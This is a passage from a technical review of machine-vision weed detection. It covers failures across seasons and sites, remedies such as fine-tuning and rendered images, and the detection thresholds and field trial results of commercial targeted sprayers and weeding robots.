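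Performance on barley was hardly affected. Farmers sow it in regular rows every year, but the weeds vary in species, density and growth stage when the drone flies over. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss between seasons mainly to these changes in the weeds. The loss was 0.091, almost five times the 0.019 that their new network design gained over the next best one under familiar conditions.

A difference in growth stage can make a network mistake the crop for weeds. *weedNet* (2017) describes a network trained on pictures of large sugar beet. On a picture of another field, taken a month earlier in the season from the same height with the same sensor, it labelled most of the young beet as weeds, so a sprayer using it would have killed most of the crop. Any unfamiliar weeds in that field wouldn't explain why the network mislabelled the beet.

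Researchers have begun to collect weed pictures to test the effect of a new season. Deng, Lu and Xu (2024), in *2SeasonWeedDet8*, released pictures of the same eight weeds taken in Mississippi cotton fields in 2021 and 2022. A developer can train a detector on one year's pictures and test it on the other's without changing the crop, region or species.

### Pictures of plants that never grew

A developer can't photograph every combination of place, season and variety, so Kamangir and colleagues also tried to generate some of the missing images. They used a 3D model of a cowpea plant to render 1,000 images for flowers and 1,000 for pods. Because the program places every flower, it can label the images without anyone drawing boxes by hand.

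Rendered pictures, though, lack the sensor noise, compression marks and exposure errors of real photographs. The researchers therefore searched for changes in noise, colour, sharpness and compression that would make the rendered pictures statistically more like real ones. The search needed real photographs but no labels. For flowers at Kearney, a detector trained only on rendered pictures scored 2.6% without these changes, and 22.8% with both the changes and an image format that keeps more detail in bright and dark areas.

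Adding five labelled photographs from Kearney raised the score to 51.8%, and ten raised it to 56.4%. Kamangir and colleagues describe this as matching or exceeding the real-data baseline, which is the 51.7% that the Davis detector scored at Kearney, not the 76.3% from familiar conditions. The rendered pictures and five photographs worked about as well as the whole Davis training set, which could save a lot of labelling, but they recovered almost none of the loss from changing sites.

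The comparison also favours the rendered pictures, because the detector that used them had five labelled photographs from Kearney and the Davis detector had none. A fairer test would give the Davis detector the same five.

Rendered pictures helped most where real ones were scarcest. Adding them to a single labelled photograph from Kearney raised pod detection from 8.9% to 35.4%. For flowers, also with a single photograph, they made no real difference (31.0% without and 29.5% with). They did less well on a new season. When tested on 2022, the best pod detector trained with 1,000 rendered pictures and ten labelled photographs from that season scored 35.2%, while one trained on real pictures from 2023 scored 50.2%.

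### Unlabelled pictures against a few labelled ones

A grower can take any number of photographs in their own field, but someone must still label them. Domain adaptation would avoid that work by using unlabelled photographs. *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift* compares it with fine-tuning, which here means labelling a few photographs and continuing the training on those.

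The researchers used drone pictures of cotton and soybean fields in the same part of Mississippi, along with two public weed collections. One is CoFly, which was also photographed by drone. The other is the set of ground-level pictures of twelve cotton weeds that Zdraveska and colleagues used. The table gives mAP50 as a percentage. The labelled pictures are 640 by 640 pixel tiles cut from larger photographs.

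| Trained on, then tested on | No adjustment | Better of two domain adaptation methods | 5 labelled tiles | 25 labelled tiles | Trained on the test field's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, then soybean | 57.8 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Ground-level cotton weeds, then soybean | 6.0 | 9.6 | 40.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |
| CoFly, then soybean | 4.1 | 16.7 | 37.2 | 62.9 | 76.8 |
| Soybean, then cotton | 7.5 | 8.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 37.4 |

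Domain adaptation made the cotton detector worse on soybean. The method in the table, which uses a slowly changing copy of the detector to label the new pictures, lowered the score from 57.8% to 50.3%, and adversarial training lowered it to 42.8%. Adaptation to the ground-level collection raised the soybean detector's score from 18.8% to 36.9% but lowered the CoFly detector's from 14.3% to 6.3%. The researchers used default settings. More careful tuning might have improved the results, but a farm adviser is unlikely to do it.

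Five labelled tiles beat domain adaptation in every row, though only barely on cotton, and 25 brought the cotton detector above one trained only on soybean pictures. However, these results required more labels than the tile counts suggest, because the researchers saved several versions of the detector during each run and kept the one that did best on a separate set of labelled pictures from the new field. A grower with only 25 labelled tiles would have no such set. The domain adaptation runs did poorly even with the same help.

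On cotton, 25 labelled tiles barely helped. Even a detector trained on all the cotton training pictures scored only 37.4%, so these pictures were hard for reasons that have little to do with moving between fields. Transfer from cotton to soybean scored 57.8%, against 7.5% in the other direction, largely because the soybean pictures are an easier test. The ratio of those scores therefore doesn't measure how useful each crop's pictures are for training.

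A detector can also learn from many unlabelled pictures along with some labelled ones. Deng and Lu (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Weed Detection in Vegetable Fields*, compare four methods of doing this because labelling is slow, specialised work. One approach is pseudo-labelling, in which a trained detector labels new pictures and the next round of training treats those labels as correct. *Weed Detection in Challenging Field Conditions* (2025) reports that a single round of this improved recall in difficult field conditions. However, pseudo-labelling can't easily correct a confident mistake. If a detector takes young beet for weeds, it will label the new pictures that way too, and the next round of training will reinforce the error.

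Some equipment makers promise quick adjustment to a new field. Carbon Robotics, for example, claims that a farmer can adjust its laser weeder with two or three photos. The soybean fine-tuning results make this plausible, since five tiles were enough for a large gain, but the cotton results show that it can also fail almost completely. A grower can find out which will happen only by labelling some more pictures and counting the errors.

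Developer updates can help, as they did for PlantVillage Nuru. But Nuru's old and new versions were tested on the same set of cassava pictures, so that gain doesn't show how well an update would work in the next season. To measure the value of yearly retraining, a tester would run last year's version and this year's side by side in fields that supplied no training pictures.

### Networks that start with more experience

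Developers can also add variety before training on farm images by starting from a network that has already learned from a huge general image collection. Schrag, Turkoglu and colleagues (2026) tested this on broad-leaved dock, a pasture weed, in *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images*. Their labelled training pictures came from a ground robot on three Danish dairy farms in 2021, and their test pictures came from 15 drone flights over Swiss meadows between 2022 and 2024. They cut each picture into tiles covering roughly half a square metre, and the network classified each tile by whether it contained dock.

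| Network and training | Median F1 over the Swiss flights |
|---|---|
| ResNet, trained on the Danish pictures | 0.15–0.2 |
| ResNet with domain adaptation, Danish pictures pooled | 0.36 |
| ResNet with domain adaptation, Danish farms and days kept separate | 0.45 |
| DINOv3, large version, only the last layers trained on Danish pictures | 0.5–0.6 |
| DINOv3, large version, more fully trained on Danish pictures | 0.81 |

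The ResNets, which are CNNs, first learned from large labelled collections of everyday objects or wildlife. DINOv3, a vision transformer, first learned from a far larger collection of unlabelled pictures. All the networks then learned from the same labelled pictures of dock. A lack of labelled pictures from Swiss meadows therefore can't be the only reason the ResNets failed, since DINOv3 had none either. DINOv3's earlier training may have supplied the missing variety or given it better cues to choose from, so the result fits both the missing-examples and the wrong-cues explanations.

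Domain adaptation more than doubled the ResNets' score here, but it had made the cotton detector worse on soybean. It may help most when the original network hardly works in the new setting and has little performance to lose, although the CoFly detector was an exception, falling from 14.3% to 6.3%.

Some flights scored far below the median of 0.81, and the mean F1 score for the 14 flights with dock was about 0.66. On four of those flights, no more than 21% of the tiles that the best network marked contained the weed. On one of those four, the network found every tile with dock, but its precision was only 4%, so a sprayer following it would have treated 24 clean tiles for each one with dock.

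Schrag and colleagues traced many of the false detections to dandelions with large leaves, which were rare in the Danish pictures. They doubt that more examples would solve this entirely, because dandelions and dock look so similar. On another flight, with bright light and very young plants, the annotators were unsure about three times as many tiles as they confirmed. Most of the networks also labelled parts of a parked car as dock. The Danish pictures contained no cars, so the networks had not been trained to label them "no dock". A few pictures of cars would probably fix that, but a developer has to think of including them.

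The advantage of broader pretraining also appears in disease diagnosis. In the potato tests by Benabbas and colleagues, the best vision transformer (61%) and CLIP (66%) had about twice the macro-F1 of the CNNs. A transformer architecture alone wasn't enough, since the other three transformers scored 35%, 47% and 53%. CLIP needed no labeled potato images, but it did need a written description of each disease, such as brown spots with yellow halos. Its training data may also have included some of the 281 test pictures from the internet.

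CLIP beat the best transformer on macro-F1, but the transformer was better at ranking pictures by how likely they were to show each condition. Its area under the curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, was 0.87 to 0.89, against 0.80 for CLIP. The transformer's lower macro-F1 may therefore reflect where it set the boundaries between labels, since only 7% of its training pictures showed healthy leaves, compared with 28% of the test pictures. If so, a small set of labelled field pictures could improve it just by shifting those boundaries. Only 224 of the 945 test pictures came from a farmers' app, although the whole set is sometimes described as farmers' photographs, and the published scores pool all the sources.

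Several groups have built foundation models for plants, which are large networks that developers can adapt to many tasks. *DepthCropSeg++* (2026) describes one that separates crops from the rest of the picture. It scored a mean IoU of 93.1% on its full test set, 90.1% on crop varieties missing from its training and 86.9% at night. The small drop on new varieties is consistent with the cowpea results. But these scores don't measure how well the model identifies weeds, which the barley results showed is harder than finding the crop. *FoMo4Wheat* (2025) reports that, in its developers' own tests, a model built for wheat also did well on rice and on mixed scenes with 16 weed species among eight crops.

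General models that can discuss any picture did worse on plant diseases in 2025 than their reputation might suggest. On one part of *MIRAGE* (2025), a benchmark based on conversations with agricultural experts, GPT-4.1 correctly identified about 45% of plant diseases, the best result among 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified about 41%, and the smallest open models 12% to 18%. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in that test with much stronger ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what such models can do now.

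### How much of the loss is left, and what it costs to recover

A simple ratio makes the remedies easier to compare. Let $s_{\text{home}}$ be the score of a detector trained and tested in the same conditions, $s_{\text{new}}$ the score of an unadjusted detector in new conditions, and $s_{\text{adj}}$ the score there after some remedy. The share of the loss that the remedy recovers is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{adj}} - s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{home}} - s_{\text{new}}}$$

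Five labelled tiles recovered 47% of the cotton detector's loss on soybean. Twenty-five tiles recovered 117%, which is more than 100% because the detector had by then learned from both crops. With 25 tiles, the CoFly detector recovered 81% of its loss on soybean, and the soybean detector recovered 6% of its loss on cotton. Rendered cowpea pictures with ten photographs recovered 19% of the loss on Kearney's flowers. Domain adaptation recovered at most 24% of the loss, and at worst increased it by 79%.

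These percentages are limited evidence because most of the high ones come from one soybean field, which supplied both the fine-tuning tiles and the test tiles. They show that a detector can learn a particular field with little extra training, which is useful to the person who farms it, but not that it will do any better in the next field.

Labelling enough pictures to cover many fields takes much more work. Deng, Lu and Xu's two seasons of data contain 6,664 pictures with 10,848 hand-drawn boxes, and trained people checked the weed names. At an optimistic ten seconds per box, drawing them would take about 30 hours, and the 281,725 boxes in the maize collection used by Zdraveska and colleagues would take nearly 800. Finding people who can tell the seedlings of similar weeds apart is harder than drawing the boxes.

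Those hours help most when they go into conditions missing from the training data. In cowpea, adding pictures of another related variety from a familiar site would have helped little, while pictures from another site or year could have prevented a much larger loss. Seasons are harder to cover than sites, because nobody can photograph next year's weeds in advance. The barley network trained on three seasons and still lost about a seventh of its weed score in the fourth. Neither the barley nor the cowpea study varied the number of training seasons, so it isn't clear whether ten would remove most of that loss or whether each spring would still bring weeds at a size and density absent from the training pictures. Until someone tests this, a grower's safest course is to label a few dozen pictures early each season, keep some of them out of training, and check the error rate on those before spraying.

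## Where should the line fall when a missed weed and a wasted spray cost differently?

A grower who has checked a detector's error rate still has to choose which errors to accept. A sprayer set to spray more readily misses fewer weeds but wastes more herbicide on crop and bare soil. On commercial sprayers, the grower makes this choice with a single setting, usually without knowing the detection threshold it corresponds to.

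### From pixel probabilities to open nozzles

John Deere and its subsidiary Blue River Technology released the See & Spray sprayer system in 2022. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Cameras on the boom photograph the ground, and a network gives each pixel a probability of being weed, crop or neither. If the weed probability is above the decision threshold, the software treats the pixel as weed, calculates where it lies and opens every nozzle whose droplets can reach it.

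The operator chooses one of five sensitivity settings. A higher sensitivity means a lower threshold: in 2022 the highest setting used a threshold of 0.4, the medium setting 0.7 and the lowest 0.9. A pixel with a weed probability of 0.8 opens the nozzles at the highest and medium settings but not at the lowest. At a threshold of zero the machine sprays everything, like an ordinary broadcast sprayer. Changing the setting doesn't change the network's probabilities, so it can't make the network better at telling weeds from crop.

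The spray covers much more ground than the weed. On the test machine, the nozzles were 38 cm apart and sprayed in fans at least 100 degrees wide. From half a metre up, a 100-degree fan is about 1.2 m wide at the ground, so about three nozzles can reach any one weed. Together they wet a strip almost 2 m across.

### How costs determine the threshold

Suppose it costs $s$ to spray a spot, and leaving a weed there costs $m$ in lost yield and later weed control. If the spot has a probability $p$ of holding a weed, leaving it unsprayed costs $pm$ on average. Spraying is cheaper whenever $pm$ is greater than $s$, so the best threshold is

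$$t^* = \frac{s}{m}$$

The right threshold is 0.9 if a missed weed costs the grower only 11% more than the spray that would have killed it, and 0.4 if it costs two and a half times as much.

This assumes that the herbicide doesn't hurt the crop, which is roughly true of varieties that tolerate it. If treating a crop plant by mistake costs an extra $h$, the best threshold becomes

$$t^* = \frac{s + h}{m + h}$$

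For example, suppose a treatment costs 1 cent and a missed weed costs 10 cents. With the same network and the same plants, a sprayer in a tolerant crop should use a threshold of 0.1, while a laser weeder that would destroy any crop plant it hit, at a loss of 90 cents, should fire only above 0.91.

Growers can't simply put their own numbers into these formulas. The network's probabilities may be inaccurate in a particular field, so someone has to test how each threshold performs there. The cost of a missed weed is also hard to estimate, because much of it comes in later years.

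### Eleven experiments with stakes and blue dye

In 2022, Avent and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold in 11 experiments across Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina. Five were in soybean, three in maize and three in cotton. Before each spraying, the researchers put numbered stakes beside weeds and recorded each plant's species, height, width and position relative to the crop row. They checked that the stakes didn't trigger the nozzles. Blue dye in the herbicide showed which weeds the sprayer had hit.

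They staked 7,971 weeds and analysed 7,164. Most of the excluded weeds either belonged to species with too few records or no misses, or were more than 25 cm tall and wide, a size at which the sprayer never missed.

To separate the effects of threshold, size and species, they used logistic regression, which adds up the contribution of each factor and turns the total into a probability:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 W + \beta_3 H + \beta_4 D + \beta_{\text{position}} + \beta_{\text{crop}} + \beta_{\text{species}}$$

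Here $p$ is the chance that the sprayer treats a weed, $T$ is the threshold, $W$ and $H$ are the weed's width and height in centimetres, and $D$ is the number of weeds per square metre. The last three terms are constants for the weed's position, the crop and the weed group. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of treatment, $p/(1-p)$, so adding to the right side multiplies the odds.

The threshold mattered most. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 multiplied the odds by 0.0192, so $\beta_1$ is about −4.39. Each extra centimetre of width multiplied the odds by 1.15, and each extra centimetre of height by 1.07. Weed density and crop made no measurable difference.

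At a threshold of 0.4, the sprayer treats 91.1% of pigweeds (here Palmer amaranth and its relative waterhemp) that are 2.5 cm tall and wide and stand between soybean rows. The odds of treatment are therefore 10.2 to 1. Raising the threshold to 0.7 multiplies the odds by $e^{-4.39 \times 0.3}$, or 0.27, which lowers them to 2.7 to 1, or 73.3%. At 0.9, the odds are 1.14 to 1, or 53.2%. The last column of the table applies these rates to a hectare with 1,500 such pigweeds.

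| Setting | Threshold | Chance of treatment | Missed out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.4 | 91.1% | 134 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 73.3% | 401 |
| Lowest | 0.9 | 53.2% | 702 |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 98.0% to 48.3% for pigweeds. The upper figure appears to be for broadcast spraying, not for the highest setting.)

The same equation gives the size at which a pigweed has a 90% chance of being sprayed, which is about 2 cm tall and wide at the highest setting, 8 cm at the medium setting and 13 cm at the lowest. Glufosinate, the herbicide used in the soybean and cotton experiments, works poorly on weeds larger than about 8 cm. At the lowest setting, then, the machine does not reliably spray pigweeds until they are too big for glufosinate to work well.

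The sprayer's screen shows the operator the name of the setting, but not the threshold or the chance of a miss. Deere can also change the thresholds from year to year. Avent and colleagues suggest letting the operator enter a weed size, so that the software can pick a threshold with at least a 90% chance of treating weeds of that size.

The dye shows which weeds the sprayer hit, not which ones the network detected. Some weeds must have been hit only because the nozzles had opened for a detected neighbour, and Avent and colleagues think this probably inflated the treatment rates. A sprayer with narrower fans might miss more weeds. If this happened often, weeds in dense patches should have been hit more often, but they weren't. Crowding also hides weeds from the camera, which may have cancelled the effect.

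Avent and colleagues again staked weeds that had survived the first spraying, and noticed that the sprayer didn't readily miss these injured plants during the second. This is rare evidence on how herbicide damage affects recognition, but they give no counts, and the survivors had had time to grow, which makes any weed easier to detect.

The equation also assumes that the threshold changes the odds by the same factor for every species and size, and it ignores differences between sites. Weeds in the same field share light, soil and software, so the 7,164 weeds in 11 experiments provide less information than 7,164 independent observations would. Deere has updated the system since 2022, so current machines may miss fewer weeds. Deere and Blue River funded the work, and three of the researchers were Blue River employees, although the results for the lower settings were unfavorable.

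### Weeds hit and ground sprayed

These experiments scored the sprayer by the share of weeds it hit. Most weed detection research instead reports mAP, which rewards predictions that fit each weed closely, but a sprayer that wets a strip 2 m wide doesn't need that precision.

Darbyshire, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, propose two other measures:

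$$\text{Weed coverage rate} = \frac{\text{weeds wholly inside the sprayed area}}{\text{all weeds}}$$

$$\text{Area sprayed} = \frac{\text{ground sprayed}}{\text{all ground}}$$

One study trained several detectors on two collections of sugar beet pictures and simulated a spray boom with one to four nozzles across each picture. Spraying 30% of the ground covered 93% of the weeds. The study put the hit rate of broadcast spraying at around 98%.

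On one collection, mAP had almost no relationship with either measure. On the other, detectors with a higher mAP covered slightly more weeds but also tended to spray more ground. Part of the reason is that mAP penalises false detections in the same way wherever they fall. A false detection beside a real weed adds little spray because the nozzle is already open, while one on clean ground opens another nozzle.

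The simulation left out spray drift and the delay before a nozzle opens. The test pictures came from the same fields as the training pictures, so coverage in a new field would probably be lower. Both measures also count every missed weed equally, whether it dies in the shade of the crop or sheds seed.

### Three seasons in an Arkansas soybean field

Researchers have to return to the same plots for several years to learn how missed weeds affect later weed populations. In *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer*, Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues (2025) did this at Keiser, Arkansas, from 2022 to 2024. They compared broadcast spraying with See & Spray at its highest and lowest settings, with six plots for each. Every plot received the same broadcast herbicides at planting, then two sprayings after the weeds had come up.

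At harvest, the researchers counted the escapes, which are weeds that survive control. They also took soil from each plot before the first season and after the last to measure the seedbank, the living weed seeds in the soil. In a greenhouse, they counted and pulled the seedlings that emerged for four weeks, froze the soil for two, and went through this cycle four times. The seedling counts below are from the accepted manuscript of *Weed Population Impacts Using Targeted Herbicide Applications with See & Spray™*, and the other figures are from the final version.

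| | Broadcast | Highest setting | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area sprayed, first spraying | 100% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Area sprayed, second spraying | 100% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| Palmer amaranth escapes per hectare | 268 | 343 | 1,380 |
| Palmer amaranth seedlings from soil, per m², 2022 | 780 | 569 | 634 |
| The same, 2024 | 1,563 | 1,645 | 2,880 |
| Cost of the two sprayings, per hectare | $227.22 | $140.89 | $118.57 |
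| Soybean yield, kg per hectare | 4,220 | 4,350 | 4,480 |

The highest setting achieved about four fifths of the lowest setting's savings, with a quarter as many escapes. The lowest setting's extra savings came from the first spraying. At the second, it sprayed almost as much ground as the highest, probably because many of the weeds it had missed were now large enough to detect. Photographs of one plot show missed weeds that had grown too big to control by the second spraying and were reproducing by harvest.

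At the lowest setting, the number of weeds of all species at spraying time rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third, an average increase of 262% a year. In the other plots, the number rose by 67% a year, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no increase.

According to the paper's abstract, the seedbank didn't increase under broadcast spraying or the highest setting, but the counts doubled under broadcast spraying and nearly tripled under the highest setting. The statistical test compared the three treatments with one another, and only the lowest setting differed from the other two. Palmer amaranth can spread more than 5 m in a year and the plots were under 8 m wide, so seed may also have moved between them. That would make the lowest setting look less harmful than it was and the other two treatments look worse.

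The growth probably had a second cause besides missed weeds. The spray also contained residual herbicides, which stay in the soil and stop seedlings from emerging, and ground the machine left unsprayed got none. Even excluding weeds missed at the first spraying, the lowest-setting plots had 4,310 weeds per hectare at the second, compared with 989 at the highest setting and 840 under broadcast spraying. Some of the weeds in the lowest-setting plots must have come from the growing seedbank and some from soil without residual herbicide. A grower who broadcasts the residual herbicide, as the University of Arkansas weed scientists advise, would probably see weed numbers grow more slowly.

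The highest setting had 75 more escapes per hectare than broadcast spraying but wasn't measurably worse. However, with only six plots per treatment in a single field, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference.

### The case for spraying only large weeds

Avent and colleagues write that Deere's lowest setting suits growers who want to treat only large weeds, and isn't meant for ordinary spraying. One example is treating volunteer maize in soybeans. Another is using a sprayer with two tanks, which broadcasts one herbicide to kill small weeds and aims a second at the large weeds that the first wouldn't kill. Small weeds that the camera misses still get a dose of the broadcast herbicide.

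A low setting can also work well where few weeds come up. In *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns*, Temple reports on 2025 trials by John Wallace of Penn State in commercial soybean fields. Effective herbicides at planting had left few weeds, and the sprayer treated about 10% of the ground at its lowest setting. It hit 83% of the weeds, compared with 97% for broadcast spraying. Most of the weeds that escaped were 5 to 10 cm tall before harvest and hardly competed with the crop, though they still produced some seed.

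The Arkansas yields also favour the lowest setting, whose plots produced 260 kg more soybeans per hectare than the broadcast plots. The researchers suggest that soybeans use energy to break down herbicide, so unsprayed plants could put more into growth. But they call the result difficult to explain and warn that it may not hold with other herbicides or in weedier fields.

The main argument against the lowest setting is that growers often can't correct a miss. A young Palmer amaranth can grow 29 cm in a week. The glufosinate label requires at least five days between doses in soybean and ten in cotton, and growers usually wait about 14. A seedling that was easy to kill at the first spraying can therefore be far too large by the second. *Optimizing John Deere See & Spray™*, an advice sheet for Arkansas growers by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, says that a Palmer amaranth missed at the first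 targeted spraying will probably be uncontrollable. It recommends at least the high setting for pigweed and the lowest for volunteer crops.

Herbicide resistance makes the possible cost of a missed weed much larger. One Arkansas population of Palmer amaranth resists postemergence herbicides that attack the plant in seven different ways. A field with more weeds is more likely to contain one with a new resistance gene, and large weeds are more likely to survive a dose and pass such genes on. If a herbicide stops working, its replacement usually costs more.

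The link between the setting and resistance is plausible but untested. A weed that the spray misses entirely gains no advantage from resistance, and seed from susceptible weeds could dilute the resistance genes in a field. The Arkansas trial counted weeds but didn't test whether they had become more resistant. Even if resistance didn't increase, the growth in escapes and the seedbank is a reason to avoid the lowest setting in pigweed fields.

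### A sprayer that targets green plants between the rows

ONE SMART SPRAY, from a joint venture of Bosch and BASF, offers a similar choice but defines its target differently. In a growing crop, it detects the crop rows and sprays green plants between them. Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control*, tested it in maize and soybean in Kansas and Illinois in 2022 and 2023. The system had three thresholds, Efficacy, Balanced and Savings, whose values the manufacturer keeps secret. Efficacy is the most sensitive.

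In a Kansas soybean field in 2023, weeds covered 1.8% of the ground six weeks after broadcast spraying, compared with 3.4% after spraying on the Efficacy setting, 5.5% on Balanced and 4.4% on Savings. In Illinois maize that year, herbicide cost $188 per hectare for broadcast spraying, $129 for Efficacy, $158 for Balanced and $128 for Savings. Balanced was the highest of the three settings on both measures. If only the thresholds mattered, it should have fallen between the other two, so some of these differences must be due to chance or differences between plots.

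Barnhart and colleagues recommend the Efficacy setting because it usually controlled weeds about as well as broadcast spraying, and its herbicide costs were never measurably higher than those of the less sensitive settings. A grower who chose Savings would have accepted a higher risk of missed weeds for little or no gain. However, See & Spray's lowest setting did save money compared with its highest, so the trade-off varies by machine. Barnhart and colleagues didn't include machine or subscription costs or measure the seedbank.

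ONE SMART SPRAY also has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the threshold. When the maize leaves hid the ground between the rows, it switched to broadcast spraying. Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* says the system can do the same under heavy weed pressure. Broadcast spraying protects against missed weeds but reduces savings, which averaged $43 per hectare in the Kansas maize compared with $123 in soybean.

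The researchers also tried spraying a basic dose of foliar herbicide everywhere and adding more where the machine detected weeds. In soybean, this left the least weedy ground at all locations. An undetected weed still gets the basic dose, so a miss does less harm. That lowers $m$ in $t^* = s/m$, which makes a higher threshold for the extra dose reasonable.

### What an escape would have to cost

The Arkansas figures give a rough idea of how much an escaped weed must cost for each option to be the best choice. Compared with the highest setting, the lowest saved $22.32 per hectare a year and left 1,037 more escapes, or about 2 cents saved per extra escape. Compared with broadcast spraying, the highest setting saved $86.33 and left 75 more escapes, or about $1.15 per extra escape. On costs alone, the highest setting is best if each escape eventually costs the grower between 2 cents and $1.15.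 The lowest setting is best below that range, and broadcast spraying is best above it.

The upper figure is very uncertain, because the 75 extra escapes could be due to chance. The lower one depends on whether the difference in yield is real. The lowest setting yielded 130 kg more than the highest. At an assumed price of 40 cents per kilogram, that would be worth $52 and would raise the break-even cost from 2 cents to about 7.

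Even 7 cents is a low price for a plant that can produce up to 600,000 seeds. Leaving yield aside, the lowest setting saved $67 per hectare more than the highest over three seasons. Lovett (2025), in *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology*, puts the average cost of herbicide for spraying after weeds emerge at $20 per acre, or about $49 per hectare. If the extra weeds force the grower to spray once more in the fourth year, that would cancel most of the saving, and a second extra spraying would turn it into a loss.

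More weeds also reduce herbicide savings. Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* describes trials in Nebraska in which savings depended largely on weed density. In maize in 2022, targeted spraying saved 94% of the herbicide at the first spraying and 87% at the second, but in another case it saved no more than 5%. A sprayer setting that lets missed weeds build up seed in the soil therefore makes the machine less useful in later years. The Arkansas plots hadn't reached that point after three seasons, and the researchers plan to continue the trial.

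The best threshold therefore depends partly on how long the grower will farm the field. Someone renting it for one season saves money with the lowest setting and leaves the seeds to the next tenant, while an owner will have to deal with them. Deere's fee also depends only on the current season. In the Arkansas calculations, it was $12.36 for each hectare the machine didn't spray, so Deere earns more when the machine leaves more ground unsprayed, whether that ground had no weeds or the machine missed them.

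## Does evidence beyond a single picture work better?

Besides a single picture, a machine or an app can use the plant's position, a mark put on the crop, or several leaves from the same plant, and it can leave doubtful cases to a person. Position has the strongest field evidence, because several research groups have counted the weeds that remained after machines relied on it. Marking the crop comes second. It worked in 14 field trials, but its developers ran all of them. Checking several leaves is supported by one trial with 50 plants. Leaving doubtful cases to a person has the weakest evidence, because the closest study measured a network's confidence in new vineyards but didn't test a rule for when to ask a person.

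### Treating every plant outside the row as a weed

Farmers sow most field crops in straight rows, while weeds come up anywhere. A machine that can find the rows, such as ONE SMART SPRAY, can therefore treat every plant between them as a weed without identifying its species.

Hoes can follow the same rule. In *A comparison of seven innovative robotic weeding systems and reference herbicide strategies*, Gerhards, Risser and colleagues tested machines in sugar beet and rapeseed in southwestern Germany in 2021 and 2022. One was a tractor-mounted hoe that used a camera to detect the strips with the most green pixels and kept its blades 2.5 cm away from them. Compared with untreated plots, it reduced weeds by 90% in beet and 70% in rapeseed, where most of the weeds were volunteer barley plants taller than the crop. It destroyed at most 7% of the crop plants, but it couldn't reach weeds within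 the row. In beet, adding finger-shaped tools that weed between the crop plants raised the reduction to 93%. The hoe with these tools cost €221 per hectare, compared with €307 for broadcast herbicide at that site.

A Dutch and Brazilian project tried to find soybean rows with an even simpler sensor. Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil*, describe four years of experiments with WEED-IT, which detects the fluorescence of chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves. The sensor can tell plants from soil but not soybeans from weeds. Brazilian farmers commonly drive their sprayers across the rows at 30 to 45 degrees, so the rows pass under the sensor at regular intervals. If the rows are $r$ apart and the sprayer crosses them at an angle $\alpha$, it meets a row every

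$$d = \frac{r}{\sin \alpha}$$

For rows 45 cm apart and an angle of 30 degrees, that is every 90 cm.

The software applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into regular waves and gives the strength of each. It picks the strongest wave with roughly the expected spacing, here 70 to 110 cm. It then extends this wave two metres ahead, to give the nozzles time to open, and treats each peak as a crop row. Three metres of driving provide enough data for the prediction. If the sensor detects a plant outside the predicted rows, the software counts it as a weed.

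The method failed just after the soybeans emerged, because the sensor couldn't yet detect the seedlings well enough to show the rows. It failed again when the leaves of neighbouring rows met. Kool and colleagues calculate the share of the gap between two rows over which the sensor sees no crop:

$$D = 1 - \frac{w \cos \alpha}{a}$$

Here $w$ is the width of the sensor's beam and $a$ is the width of the gap between the leaves. With a 12.5 cm beam and an angle of 30 degrees, $D$ is 76% when the gap is 45 cm. It falls to 28% when the leaves narrow the gap to 15 cm, and to zero at about 11 cm.

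Uneven crops caused the third failure. In Brazil, bad weather and wildlife thinned parts of the crop, and in the last season the soybeans emerged so poorly that the rows were hard to distinguish. A missing stretch of row removes a peak from the signal and a clump of weeds can add one, so no single wave stands out. Driving parallel to the rows also failed, because the sensor then crosses no rows.

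That season's records of where the weeds stood were too imprecise to test weed detection. The project therefore shows that a sprayer can predict the rows of a regular crop for part of the season, but it doesn't show how many weeds the sprayer would hit.

### Recording where each seed fell

The FarmDroid FD20, a Danish robot, sows the crop itself and records the position of every seed using satellite navigation accurate to a few centimetres, so it doesn't have to find the rows later. On later passes it hoes everywhere except a small safety zone around each recorded position. It can start before the crop emerges, as it did in *Test results with weeding robots*, the seed company KWS's account of its own beet trials.

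A seed map can also distinguish crops from weeds when appearance can't. Rapeseed made up 15% of the weeds in one of the German beet trials, and the FD20 hoed it like any other weed. A year earlier, at the same research station, the same type of robot had treated rapeseed as the crop. In principle, the map could separate sown maize from volunteer maize in the same row, although none of these trials tested that.

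The table compares the FD20 with two machines that use cameras and neural networks to recognise plants. All the figures are from Gerhards and colleagues, and each comes from a single experiment.

| Machine and crop | How it identifies the crop | Reduction in weeds | Crop plants lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD20, beet, 2022 | Seed map | 94% | 1% |
| FD20, rapeseed, 2021 | Seed map | 90% | 31% |
| Farming Revolution W4, beet, 2021 | Camera and network | 93% | 40% |
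| KULT-iSelect, beet, 2022 | Camera and network | 94% | 0% |

(For the FD20 in rapeseed, the paper's text gives a loss of 31% and its summary table 40%.)

The heavy loss in rapeseed shows the weakness of a machine that doesn't check where the plants are. The safety zone was 3 cm across, so a seedling that came up 2 cm from its recorded position was outside it. Gerhards and colleagues list displaced seeds, imprecise steering and burial under loose soil among the possible causes of such losses. The rapeseed was also sown more closely than the beet, at 7 to 12 cm apart instead of 18 cm, which left the blades less room.

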